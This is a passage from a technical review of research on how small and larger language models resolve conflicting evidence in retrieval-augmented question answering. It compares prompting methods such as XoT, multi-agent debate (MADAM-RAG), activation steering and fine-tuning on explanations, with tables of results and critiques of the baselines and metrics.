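| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.8 | 19.2 | 41.2 | 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 13.5 | 47.1 | 30.3 |
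| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 79.2 | 32.6 | 48.7 | 40.7 |

The first three models did much better when the text was false than when the triple was, so they tended to follow the triple. Qwen3-8B did so by far the most, scoring lowest of the three when the triple was false and highest when the text was false. The three models' averages are almost identical, which suggests that they differed in how much they relied on the triple but hardly at all in how well they could tell true from false.

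The fourth model, which its developer trained to reason before answering, had a weaker preference and a higher average. It is also nearly four times as large as Qwen3-8B, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

### Why chain-of-thought helped in one direction

When the triple was false, chain-of-thought raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, which did slightly worse. When the text was false, weaker models such as Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B made more errors with chain-of-thought, while GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models still benefited.

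Zhao and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote when the text was false and found that the models often justified their choice by citing the "detailed context provided in the text". A single-source question has fewer than two triples on average but over 300 tokens of text, so a model that looks for the better-supported answer will find more support in the text.

In one of their examples, the question is in which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The text attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon, and a true triple gives his place of death as New York City. A false paragraph about Los Angeles, more than 200 words long, lists him among the notable people who died there. GPT-4o gave both cities when asked directly. With chain-of-thought, it noted the disagreement, rated the text as more reliable because of its detail, and answered Los Angeles.

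The detail in that paragraph provides no independent support for Los Angeles, because GPT-4o wrote such texts from the false triples. The model did identify the conflict in its chain-of-thought, which is the first step in a comparison, but then used a bad rule to resolve it.

A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, gave ten models, including Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, pairs of conflicting claims with evidence presented as text, triples, tables or Wikipedia-style fact boxes. When both sources had the same format, the models favoured the one with more entries. The models also chose structured sources over plain text more often as the researchers added entries to the structured sources.

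The same experiment gives reason to doubt that models generally prefer triples. When the text and the triples contained nearly the same facts, the models favoured the triples in only 33.6% of the replies that took one side. Part of the difference may arise because Liu and colleagues let the models discuss both claims, whereas the direct prompt in ConflictQA asked only for an answer. Because the preference changes with the set-up, it does not reliably predict how a model will treat a new kind of document.

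### Listing the candidates before choosing

Zhao and colleagues designed a two-stage prompt called XoT (explanation-based thinking) to keep models from settling on one source too early. In the first stage, the model lists every answer that some part of the evidence supports, without judging any of them. It writes a short explanation for each, based on the evidence but without naming the source. In the second stage, the model considers how the explanations conflict and gives its final answer.

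On the Nixon question, GPT-4o listed New York City and Los Angeles, explained each in one sentence, and then correctly chose New York City. Its explanations mentioned "the structured triple" and "the unstructured text", despite the instruction not to name sources. The two explanations were about equally long, so the Los Angeles paragraph no longer had the advantage of its length.

This is close to the comparison that a two-passage task requires. The researchers reported detailed results on the single-source questions for six models, two of them small and open. Each cell shows the score with the direct prompt, followed by the score with XoT.

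| Model | Exact match, false triple | Exact match, false text | Average exact match | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 → 13.3 | 52.4 → 21.6 | 30.0 → 17.5 | 49.0 → 50.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 → 9.4 | 47.1 → 18.5 | 30.3 → 13.9 | 48.4 → 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 36.4 → 39.8 | 43.8 → 40.4 | 40.1 → 40.1 | 58.3 → 61.4 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 32.7 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 41.9 | 39.6 → 42.5 | 62.4 → 63.5 |
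| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (larger, open) | 33.2 → 36.5 | 40.2 → 36.5 | 36.7 → 36.5 | 58.7 → 59.3 |
| o3-mini (closed) | 38.0 → 39.8 | 52.6 → 38.8 | 45.3 → 39.3 | 58.8 → 57.6 |

XoT roughly halved the average exact match of both small models. Such large drops on 802 questions are not chance. Only GPT-4o gained, by 2.9 points, which is weak evidence that XoT helps it, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points if the runs were independent.

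### When a gain is only a change of preference

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the results with a false triple, where Qwen3-8B's F1 more than doubled, from 21.9 to 46.1. But its F1 fell from 76.2 to 55.4 when the text was false. The two changes nearly cancel, which is consistent with a shift in the model's preference towards the text.

The idea can be made exact for a model that always picks one of the two sources. Let a be the probability that it follows the triple when the triple is true, and b the probability that it follows the triple when the triple is false. It is right with probability a in the first case and 1 − b in the second. If the two cases are equally common, its accuracy is

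(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2.

Only the difference between a and b affects accuracy, so a prompt that lowers both by the same amount makes the model follow triples less often without changing its accuracy.

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, so average accuracy is 60%. A new prompt lowers them to 0.5 and 0.3. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70% when the triple is false but falls from 80% to 50% when the text is false, so the average is still 60%. A researcher who tested only false triples would report a gain of 30 points.

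A preference shift can still be useful to someone who knows which source is usually wrong. If a company's database is badly out of date and its documents are not, a prompt that favours text will raise accuracy. The same prompt would lower accuracy at a company with the opposite problem.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger open model with an optional reasoning mode, shows a similar pattern. Without reasoning, it scored 30.3% in exact match when the triple was false and 53.4% when the text was false. With reasoning, it scored 33.2% and 40.2%. The gap shrank from 23.1 points to 6.9, but the average fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. Some of that loss is unrelated to conflicts, because reasoning also lowered exact match from 86.4% to 79.3% on questions whose sources agreed.

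### How naming both answers raises F1

Qwen3-8B's average exact match fell by 12.5 points, while its average F1 rose slightly. A preference shift alone would have left average exact match unchanged. The most likely reason for the fall is that XoT asks the model to list both answers, and the model then often fails to drop one.

Suppose the right answer is New York City and the model replies "New York City, Los Angeles". Half of its answers are right, so precision is 1/2. It has named everything in the reference, so recall is 1. Then

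F1 = 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

and exact match is 0. The same holds for questions with several right answers, because Zhao and colleagues added as many wrong answers as there were right ones. A model that named every candidate on every question would therefore score 67 in F1 and 0 in exact match. One that tossed a coin between the two sources would score about 50 in both, so F1 rewards a model for refusing to choose.

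The gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how often models named both answers. If all of Qwen3-8B's partial credit came from doing this, the model named both on about 29% of the single-source questions with the direct prompt and about 50% with XoT. The true shares are probably lower, because a model also earns partial credit when it leaves out one of several right answers.

On this reading, the loss in exact match overstates the harm to the model's judgement. ConflictQA lets a model give several answers, and some of these failures might disappear if the second stage required exactly one. But the model might still choose the wrong answer, and the two small models' scores don't suggest that they had become better at telling the sources apart.

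Liu and colleagues also found that models could acknowledge both answers without choosing well between them. In Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, they adjusted the attention weights, which control how much each part of the prompt influences the next word, so that both sources received equal total weight. The models then acknowledged both claims more often, but when they took a side, they favoured the same formats as before.

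### Where the two-stage prompt helped

XoT worked better on the two-source questions, at least for larger or closed models. GPT-4o's average exact match rose from 39.1% to 44.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36.1% to 40.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 38.1% to 43.1%, while o3-mini's barely changed. GPT-4o improved both when the triple was false (from 33.7% to 42.8%) and when the text was false (from 44.4% to 46.5%), so its gain was more than a shift in which source it preferred.

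One plausible explanation is that two-source questions take more steps to answer, so writing out the reasoning helps more. The model has to identify who said the quotation before it can look for where he died. Listing candidates with explanations makes it work through both steps for each answer, whereas on a single-source question it can take the candidates directly from the text.

XoT raised the small models' F1 but lowered their exact match. Qwen3-8B's average F1 rose from 47.5 to 53.1, while its exact match fell from 27.6% to 19.7%. For Mistral-7B, F1 rose from 32.6 to 44.4 and exact match fell from 22.3% to 18.1%. Mistral-7B's direct answers were especially bad when the triple was false, and there XoT raised F1 from 13.3 to 37.8. XoT therefore helps a reader who wants to see the right answer somewhere in the reply, but the direct prompt works better for someone who needs a single answer.

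Closed models also benefit from a structured comparison in a related task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave models a false document that contradicted well-established facts or the original source. Their prompt has five steps:

1. State the answer that the document implies.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the premise responsible and check it against established history or science.
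5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

On 2,250 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with an ordinary prompt, 63.7% with plain chain-of-thought and 78.1% with the five steps. On three Claude models, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 5.4 points, while the five steps raised it by 2.2 to 4.6 points.

Gemini scored 73.5% when told only to use the document but override it where it contradicted established facts, so much of its improvement didn't require the comparison. The five steps raised the score further, mainly on documents with a swapped name (79.3% to 88.0%) or a logical contradiction (75.4% to 83.2%). With changed dates or added distractions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

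All these documents were false, so a model could have scored higher just by trusting documents less. That can't fully explain Gemini's result, because it scored only 44.7% from memory alone. It must have used something in the documents, and a passage with a swapped name often still contains details that fit the original name. ConflictQA's false texts contain fewer such details, because GPT-4o wrote them to fit the wrong answer.

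### Conflicts between texts

When both sources are ordinary text, a model can't choose by format, but it can still choose by position. In these experiments, the order of the sources has a large effect, sometimes favoring the first and sometimes the second.

Han and colleagues tested small open models on pairs of contradictory health pages and found that page order had the largest effect on Phi-4, whose accuracy was 19.3 points higher when the correct page came first. Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with the correct page first and 75.9% with it second, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 70.5% and 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's difference of 2.1 points was not statistically significant. On the question of whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B's probability of "yes" was almost 100% with the pages in one order and almost 0% in the other.

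The models in that study wrote no reasoning, and most would have done better without the pages. They averaged 82.4% from memory alone and about 77% with both pages. Their remembered answers were usually right on these questions, and the conflicting pages often led them to answer differently.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also points to an advantage for early evidence. When the documents disagreed, models were less likely to abandon their original answer if the evidence for it came first. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, found that the effect of order depended on the model. When Encyclopedia Britannica contradicted Reddit, putting the encyclopedia first made Gemma 3 27B less accurate by 1.0 to 16.1 points (a 95% interval), but made Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, more accurate by 9.0 to 24.4 points.

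Reasoning may reduce these order effects. On ConflictQA's single-source questions, moving the correct evidence from second place to first raised Mistral-7B's exact match by more than 8 points, whether the triple or the text was false. The same move raised Qwen3-8B's exact match by 8.7 points when the triple was false and lowered it by 0.9 points when the text was false. The scores of o3-mini changed by less than a point, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to order with its reasoning mode on. *The SMeL Test* also found no clear order effect for o3-mini.

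The dataset by Yang and colleagues directly tests written reasoning on conflicts between texts. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), and the closed models GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the dataset's six conflict types have a single correct answer, and for these the researchers prompted the model to analyse all the evidence and think step by step.

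Even with that instruction, Llama 3.1-8B scored below 28% on all three. GPT-OSS-20B, another small open model by parameter count, scored much higher, with 35.7% on inference, 51.8% on misinformation and 63.2% on changes over time. These results show that asking for step-by-step reasoning is far from enough, but not whether it helped, because there was no direct-answer condition.

Part of the problem may be a bias towards earlier evidence, which Yang and colleagues found in summaries. They estimated how much each passage raised the probability of the summary a model wrote. Because passages can overlap, they averaged each passage's effect over every combination of the others (its Shapley value). In Llama 3.1-8B's summaries of texts about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total effect. With about three passages per question, an even share would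 be roughly a third. When they shuffled the passages, whichever came first still accounted for 59.0%.

The model's internal states, called activations, showed the same bias. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. When Llama 3.1-8B read all the passages together, its activations were closer to those it had for the first passage alone than an even mixture would be. The researchers tried to correct this without further training:

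1. On a fifth of the data, run the model on each passage separately and on all of them together.
2. Average the activations from the separate runs to get a neutral point μ, and call the activations from the combined run c.
3. Average μ − c over these examples and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u for each layer.
4. On the remaining data, add u to the activations at every step as the model writes.

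They compared this with a push in another direction, which makes a model rely more on its documents in general. The table gives Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy in percent.

| Condition | Inference | Misinformation | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With a general push towards the documents | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| With a push towards the neutral point | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 |

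Yang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that position bias was limiting the model's performance. But the general push, which doesn't target that bias, achieved more than half of each gain, so correcting the bias may explain only the smaller part. GPT-OSS-20B, which started from higher scores, gained less from the push towards the neutral point: 10.0 points on inference, 4.2 on misinformation and 0.9 on changes over time.

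These gains came on top of step-by-step prompting, so Llama 3.1-8B could evidently use the same passages better than it did through written reasoning alone. Changing activations requires access to the model's weights, which open models provide.

### A much larger gain, from a doubtful baseline

The most favourable result for prompting comes from a simpler task. *OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a story in which a book makes a false claim and a reader called Mike disagrees. The model has to say whether Mike is right. In one example, the book describes tulips as generally black and Mike thinks they are generally purple.

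With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.2-3B reached 74.9% and Llama 3.1-8B reached 69.5%. The reported baseline for the 8B model was close to zero (0.15% in one place and 0.03% in another). For the 3B model, it was 0.9% in one place and 23.9% in another, so the size of that model's gain is uncertain.

A baseline near zero is strange for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would score about 50%. The same 8B model scored 98.5% when it judged a single statement without a story. It had evidently learned most of the facts, and something about the story or the prompt made it fail.

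The prompt is a likely cause of the low scores. The researchers told the model both to think step by step and to reply only "yes" or "no", and they capped replies at 32 tokens. They counted any reply without a usable yes or no as wrong, so a model that began to reason could have run out of tokens before it answered. The template also attributes the false claim to the book and the true one to Mike. If every question follows it, "yes" is always correct, and a model that leaned towards "no" would score near zero.

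Results from other prompts on the same task fit this suspicion, at least for the larger model. Five solved examples raised Llama 3.1-8B to 66.0%, almost as high as chain-of-thought did, which suggests that much of its problem was understanding the question. Adding correct background facts to the prompt brought it only to 7.0%. The 3B model fits less well, because five examples brought it to just 19.5%, far below its score with chain-of-thought. Written reasoning may well have helped it sort out who claimed what, but measuring how much would require a test with both possible answers in equal numbers and a sound direct baseline.

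## Letting copies of a model argue for each passage

When one model reads all the passages together, a long or early passage can outweigh the others before any comparison begins. XoT has the model list the candidate answers first to prevent this. A more drastic remedy is to give each passage to a separate copy of the model and then have the copies argue. This has brought large gains on some tests, but with models bigger than the small open ones this report covers. With small models, reading the passages separately sometimes helps a great deal, but the evidence that arguing helps is much weaker.

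### How the debate works

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed a method called MADAM-RAG. All its parts are the same language model with different prompts:

1. Each passage goes to its own copy of the model, called an agent. The agent sees only the question and that passage, and replies with an answer and an explanation.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the replies. It lists every answer it considers correct, or replies "unknown", and explains why.
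3. Each agent receives its passage again, together with the aggregator's answer and explanation, and may revise its reply.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is the result.

The aggregator never sees the passages, so it depends on what the agents report.

In the researchers' example, the question is what year Michael Jordan was born. The first passage says that the basketball player was born in 1963. The second is about a Berkeley professor of the same name, born in 1956. The third is also about the basketball player, with his birth year changed to 1998. The fourth describes his college and early professional career and gives no birth year.

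In the first round, the agents answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The aggregator accepts 1963 and 1956, which belong to two different people, and rejects 1998. In the second round, the first two agents keep their answers, the third fails to justify 1998, and the final answer is 1963 and 1956.

A model could reject 1998 from memory, since the player is so famous. The first and fourth passages also contain evidence against that year, because both date his NBA career from 1984. But only the fourth agent mentions 1984, while explaining that it has no birth year to report. If it had replied only "unknown", the aggregator would not have received this evidence.

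With only the first and third passages, this becomes the two-passage task. One agent reports 1963 and the other 1998, each describing its passage accurately. Neither passage dominates the other, but the aggregator still has to choose. If the subject were obscure and the replies contained no clue, it could only guess.

### The test questions

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called RAMDocs, with 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question has one to three right answers, and one to three web passages support each answer. They also added up to two misinformation passages per question, in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two noise passages, which are irrelevant or low-quality. A question has 5.53 passages on average, of which 3.84 support a right answer, 0.61 support a wrong one, and 1.08 are noise. A reply counts as correct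 only if it includes every right answer and no wrong one.

Of the 500 questions, 400 differ from the two-passage task because they have more than one right answer. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a correct passage comes first in 476 of the 500, which helps any model that favours early evidence. When they shuffled the passages, the accuracy of an ordinary single prompt fell by an average of 1.4 points across five models.

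Wang and colleagues used two other tests, with 1,000 questions each. In AmbigDocs, the source of the RAMDocs questions, the passages support different valid answers, and the model should report them all. FaithEval questions come with conflicting passages but have only one right answer, so they are closest to the two-passage task.

### Gains on larger models

The main experiment tested three models, none of them both small and open. Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are open but about twice the size limit, and GPT-4o-mini is closed. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with all passages in a single prompt and then with MADAM-RAG.

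| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B (larger, open) | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (larger, open) | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG also beat two other baselines in every case: the model's memory alone and Astute RAG, which combines the passages with knowledge the model recalls.

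The gains on FaithEval are large, at 15.8 to 19.2 points, but the scores are surprisingly low. If a question has two candidate answers, picking one at random would score about 50%, and only Qwen2.5-72B with MADAM-RAG beat that. The models were prompted to list all correct answers, so they may often have named both candidates, which the scoring counts as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving only one answer more often.

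Llama's 1.8-point gain on RAMDocs amounts to nine questions. By McNemar's test, that gain would be significant only if there were 21 or fewer questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, which is unlikely.

The single prompt also put the model at a disadvantage by asking for the answers first and a step-by-step explanation afterwards, too late to affect the answers. MADAM-RAG's agents also answer first, but the aggregator reads their explanations before giving the final answer. A single prompt that asked for the comparison before the answer might have narrowed the gap.

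Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Llama 3.3-70B. On FaithEval, the full method scored 15.8 points higher than the single prompt. Going from one round to three added 5.3 of those points, so about two thirds of the gain came from separate reading followed by one comparison. When they simply joined the agents' replies instead of using the aggregator, accuracy fell. The size of the drop is unclear, because they put the aggregator's benefit on FaithEval at 19 points in one place but elsewhere report a first-round improvement of only 7.8 points. On RAMDocs, extra rounds with the aggregator raised precision only from 67.4% to 68.6%, and recall tended to fall slightly.

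Separate reading protected answers with little support. On 200 questions with two right answers, the researchers kept one supporting passage for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. The single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8 points, while MADAM-RAG's was steadier. When they instead added one to three false passages, MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy, although it stayed ahead of the baselines. With three false passages, the aggregator still receives answers from three agents that agree with each other.

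### Separate reading by small models

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, tested separate reading without debate on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered from one document at a time, and the most common answer was chosen. On conflicts made by swapping names, Llama 3.1-8B scored 13.9% with all documents in one prompt and 50.6% when it read them separately. Mistral-7B rose from 18.1% to 24.5%, and to 43.5% when three scoring prompts also selected the documents and weighted the votes. Qwen3-8B fell from 60.8% to 58.6% with separate reading and scoring combined. Separate reading seems to help models that get confused by several documents at once, and some small models don't have that problem.

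Llama's low starting score may exaggerate the benefit. Even on ordinary trivia questions, Llama scored 29.8% with all documents in one prompt, against 67.6% for Mistral-7B. The scoring required an exact match apart from capitals and spaces, so a right answer inside a longer sentence would have been marked wrong. Lee, Park and Lim cite F1 scores as evidence that formatting doesn't explain the gain.

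A vote also needs at least three passages, because two passages with one reader each produce a tie that has to be broken some other way.

Reading passages separately works badly when the answer depends on facts from more than one of them. On 100 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 14% right with all passages in one prompt and 12% when it read randomly chosen passages separately and voted. It got 30% right when scoring prompts were used to pick the passages and the model then read them together.

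Another risk is that an agent misses the answer in its own passage. In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B extract an answer from each passage separately, and a fixed program then grouped the answers without any debate rounds. On 300 Chinese and English examples with formulaic wording, this scored 96.7%, against 89.0% for the better of two single prompts, but a simple pattern-matching program scored 100%. When the researchers rewrote 100 examples in more natural language, separate extraction fell to 30.0%, while the better single prompt still scored 68.0%. The rest of the system made no mistakes when given the correct answer from each passage, so the failures came from the extraction step.

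### What the extra calls cost

In each round, MADAM-RAG calls the model once for each passage's agent and once for the aggregator, so n passages and t rounds take (n + 1) × t calls. A single prompt takes one call. With two passages, MADAM-RAG takes six calls if no agent changes its answer in the second round and nine if the debate runs for three rounds. An average RAMDocs question takes about 20 calls over three rounds.

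The extra calls don't guarantee a better result. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with the closed model GPT-5-mini and ran it on 921 factual questions with ten Wikipedia passages each. With no false passages added, it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions and answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for a single prompt. Across Korn's experiments on four systems, MADAM-RAG used 259 of the 359 hours of computing, partly because its agents ran one after another.

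Korn warns that the rebuilt version may understate what the original can do. In the rebuilt version, the agents read one another's full replies between rounds instead of the aggregator's summary. This follows the code that Wang and colleagues published, which differs from their description of the method.

Additions to a single prompt that take less compute than a debate have also improved scores little on RAMDocs. In experiments by Lee, Eo and colleagues, four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 14.0% and 18.2% with a single prompt. When each model first rated every passage for relevance and then answered from the top five, the scores changed by between −0.4 and +2.4 points. Mistral-7B, with room for three passages, scored 19.2% with the relevance ratings alone and 18.6% when further prompts checked the passages for consistency and conflict. The experiments did not include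 a full debate.

### Debate compared with a vote

Some of the benefit of debate between copies of a model may come simply from having several answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debating from the effect of having several answers by comparing debate among five copies with a majority vote on their first answers. All copies saw the same question, and none had a passage of its own. These are average accuracies over seven tests, in percent.

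| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds through a central copy | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The last version most resembles MADAM-RAG, because one copy combines the others' replies in each round. On average, this version did worse than a single copy. With Qwen2.5-7B, the losses came mainly from arithmetic and mathematics, and this version did slightly better than a single copy on medical and common-sense questions.

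*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports slightly more favorable results for debate. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 53.9% with plain debate and 52.6% with a vote over several of its own answers. Another form of debate scored only 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for a direct answer.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate may add nothing. Suppose every copy has confidence p in the right answer, and that this confidence carries the weight of s earlier observations. A copy then sees m replies and counts each as one more observation. On average, mp of them are right, so its expected new confidence is

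(sp + mp) / (s + m) = p.

Individual copies may change their minds, but on average they get no closer to the truth. This result assumes that copies only count answers. In MADAM-RAG, each agent has read a different passage, so its explanation can contain information that the others lack. Debate can then help if the model reading the explanations can tell good ones from bad ones.

### Whether reading arguments improves a judgement

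Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested a closely related ability in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer to each question, and ten models, including the one that wrote the answer, judged whether it was right. Each judge saw the answer alone in one condition and the answer with its trace in the other. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. Six of them were small open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

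The researchers took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematical (GSM8K and MATH-500). On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 116 questions correctly and 384 incorrectly. The table shows the share of correct and incorrect answers that the judges accepted, first without the trace and then with it. The last column shows the accuracy each judge would have if half the answers were correct. All the figures are calculated from the published results.

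| Judge | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy on an even mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90 → 97 | 77 → 92 | 56 → 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 67 → 55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75 → 85 | 19 → 57 | 78 → 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (larger, open) | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 73 → 76 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 79 → 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 81 → 74 |

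The small judges accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning, and most of the additional answers they accepted were wrong. Accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers fell for all six judges. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album in its reasoning trace, then built a plausible story that led to the wrong name, and the weaker judges accepted it.

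Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were correct in 84.0% of cases with the trace and 75.8% without it. But the trace had made it stricter about right and wrong answers alike, which raises accuracy when 77% of the answers are wrong. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted almost everything when it had the trace, so its verdicts went from 75.2% correct to 94.6%.

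An aggregator with two candidate answers must choose between one right answer and one wrong one, so accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers is the better guide. By that measure, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on Natural Questions, and its gain could be chance. On a set of mathematics answers that was actually half right and half wrong, the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%, but raised Llama 3.1-8B's from 52.9% to 63.6%. These figures are rough because the set has only 140 answers.

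A capable model's reasoning can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions, seeing its reasoning lowered the share of correct verdicts from 88.0% to 51.6% for GPT-4o and from 90.0% to 55.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then tested whether how smoothly a trace reads affects judges' decisions. When they added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of each trace, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting the same statements at the end lowered it only to 86.0%, while putting false statements at the start lowered it to 47.6%. Llama 3.1-8B's acceptance rate changed little, staying at or above 87% throughout.

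These results count against relying on a small model as aggregator, but the judges had a harder task in some ways. They saw no passages and only one side's reasoning, and an opposing argument might have exposed the errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read both sides. One copy of the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology and another copy argued for a false one, with three turns each. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among closed models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Three small open models also judged, and across all the model judges, debate brought no gain comparable to the human judges' in most settings.

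In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat a direct answer. MADAM-RAG gives its debaters the same advantage by not showing the passages to the aggregator. If there are only two short passages, the aggregator could read them itself.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. MADAM-RAG's agents are all copies of one model, so an agent with the only true passage may give up its answer too easily when several false passages agree.

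## Fine-tuning on written explanations

Unlike prompting and debate, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, by training it further on example questions. If each example includes a written explanation, the model learns to write explanations too. Reward-based training instead scores the model's own attempts. Training on short explanations has raised accuracy on questions from web search, but mostly where the search results agreed. Training on longer, structured explanations has made models much better at recognising when they cannot answer, but not consistently better at picking the right answer.

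### Short explanations for real search results

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu, Ning and colleagues measured how often ordinary web searches return conflicting answers. They took factual questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, ran each one through Google, and collected up to ten result snippets. For each question, one annotator listed the answers the snippets supported, chose the correct one, ticked reasons for the choice, and explained it in a sentence. The resulting dataset, QACC, has 1,510 questions: 394 for training, 303 for validation and 813 for testing.

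About 25% of the questions brought up snippets with conflicting answers. The researchers counted two snippets as conflicting if they would lead a reader to different answers, even if they didn't contradict each other outright. In an example from the annotators' instructions, the question is when Croatia finished third in the World Cup. An article from 2018 mentions only 1998, while reports from December 2022 describe another third place. In another example, about how long Venus takes to orbit the Sun, some snippets give 243 days, which is how long it takes to spin once.

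When the snippets conflicted, annotators most often chose the answer with the most support. They also relied on trustworthy sources and their own common sense, and less often on dates. Many of their explanations therefore probably rely on a majority, which doesn't help when there are only two passages. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and agreed with the annotator's answer on 88% of them, so some of the labels are errors or judgement calls.

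Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-Medium, a 14-billion-parameter open model, on the training and validation questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained one version to give only the answer and another to write the explanation first. The table shows exact match in percent. The question counts in the headings are calculated from the published scores.

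| Phi-3-Medium | Conflicting snippets (207) | No conflict (606) | All (813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one solved example, answer only | 42.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |
| Untrained, one solved example, explanation first | 43.5 | 55.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 44.4 | 51.3 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations | 47.3 | 57.3 | 54.7 |

Training on explanations beat training on answers by 5.2 points overall, or 42 of 813 questions. This gain would be significant by McNemar's test unless more than half of the questions changed between right and wrong. But 36 of the 42 questions gained had no conflicting snippets. On questions with conflicting snippets, the gain was 2.9 points, or six questions, which would be significant only if fewer than ten answers changed between right and wrong. F1 on these questions rose from 56.2 to 59.6.

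Prompting alone also produced more than half of the overall gain. When the untrained model was shown one solved example and asked to explain before answering, it scored 52.6%. Fine-tuning on explanations added another 2.1 points.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model to answer first and explain afterwards, it scored 53.8%, only one point less than when it explained first. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect that answer, so most of the gain from this kind of training seems to come from what the model learned during training rather than from working through a comparison before answering.

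The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on 3,610 questions from another dataset, swapping names and dates in some of the snippets to create conflicts. Training on explanations raised exact match by 3.1 points when no snippets were changed and by 3.5 points when half were. The benefit evidently carried over to new questions, but it was almost as large without planted conflicts as with them.

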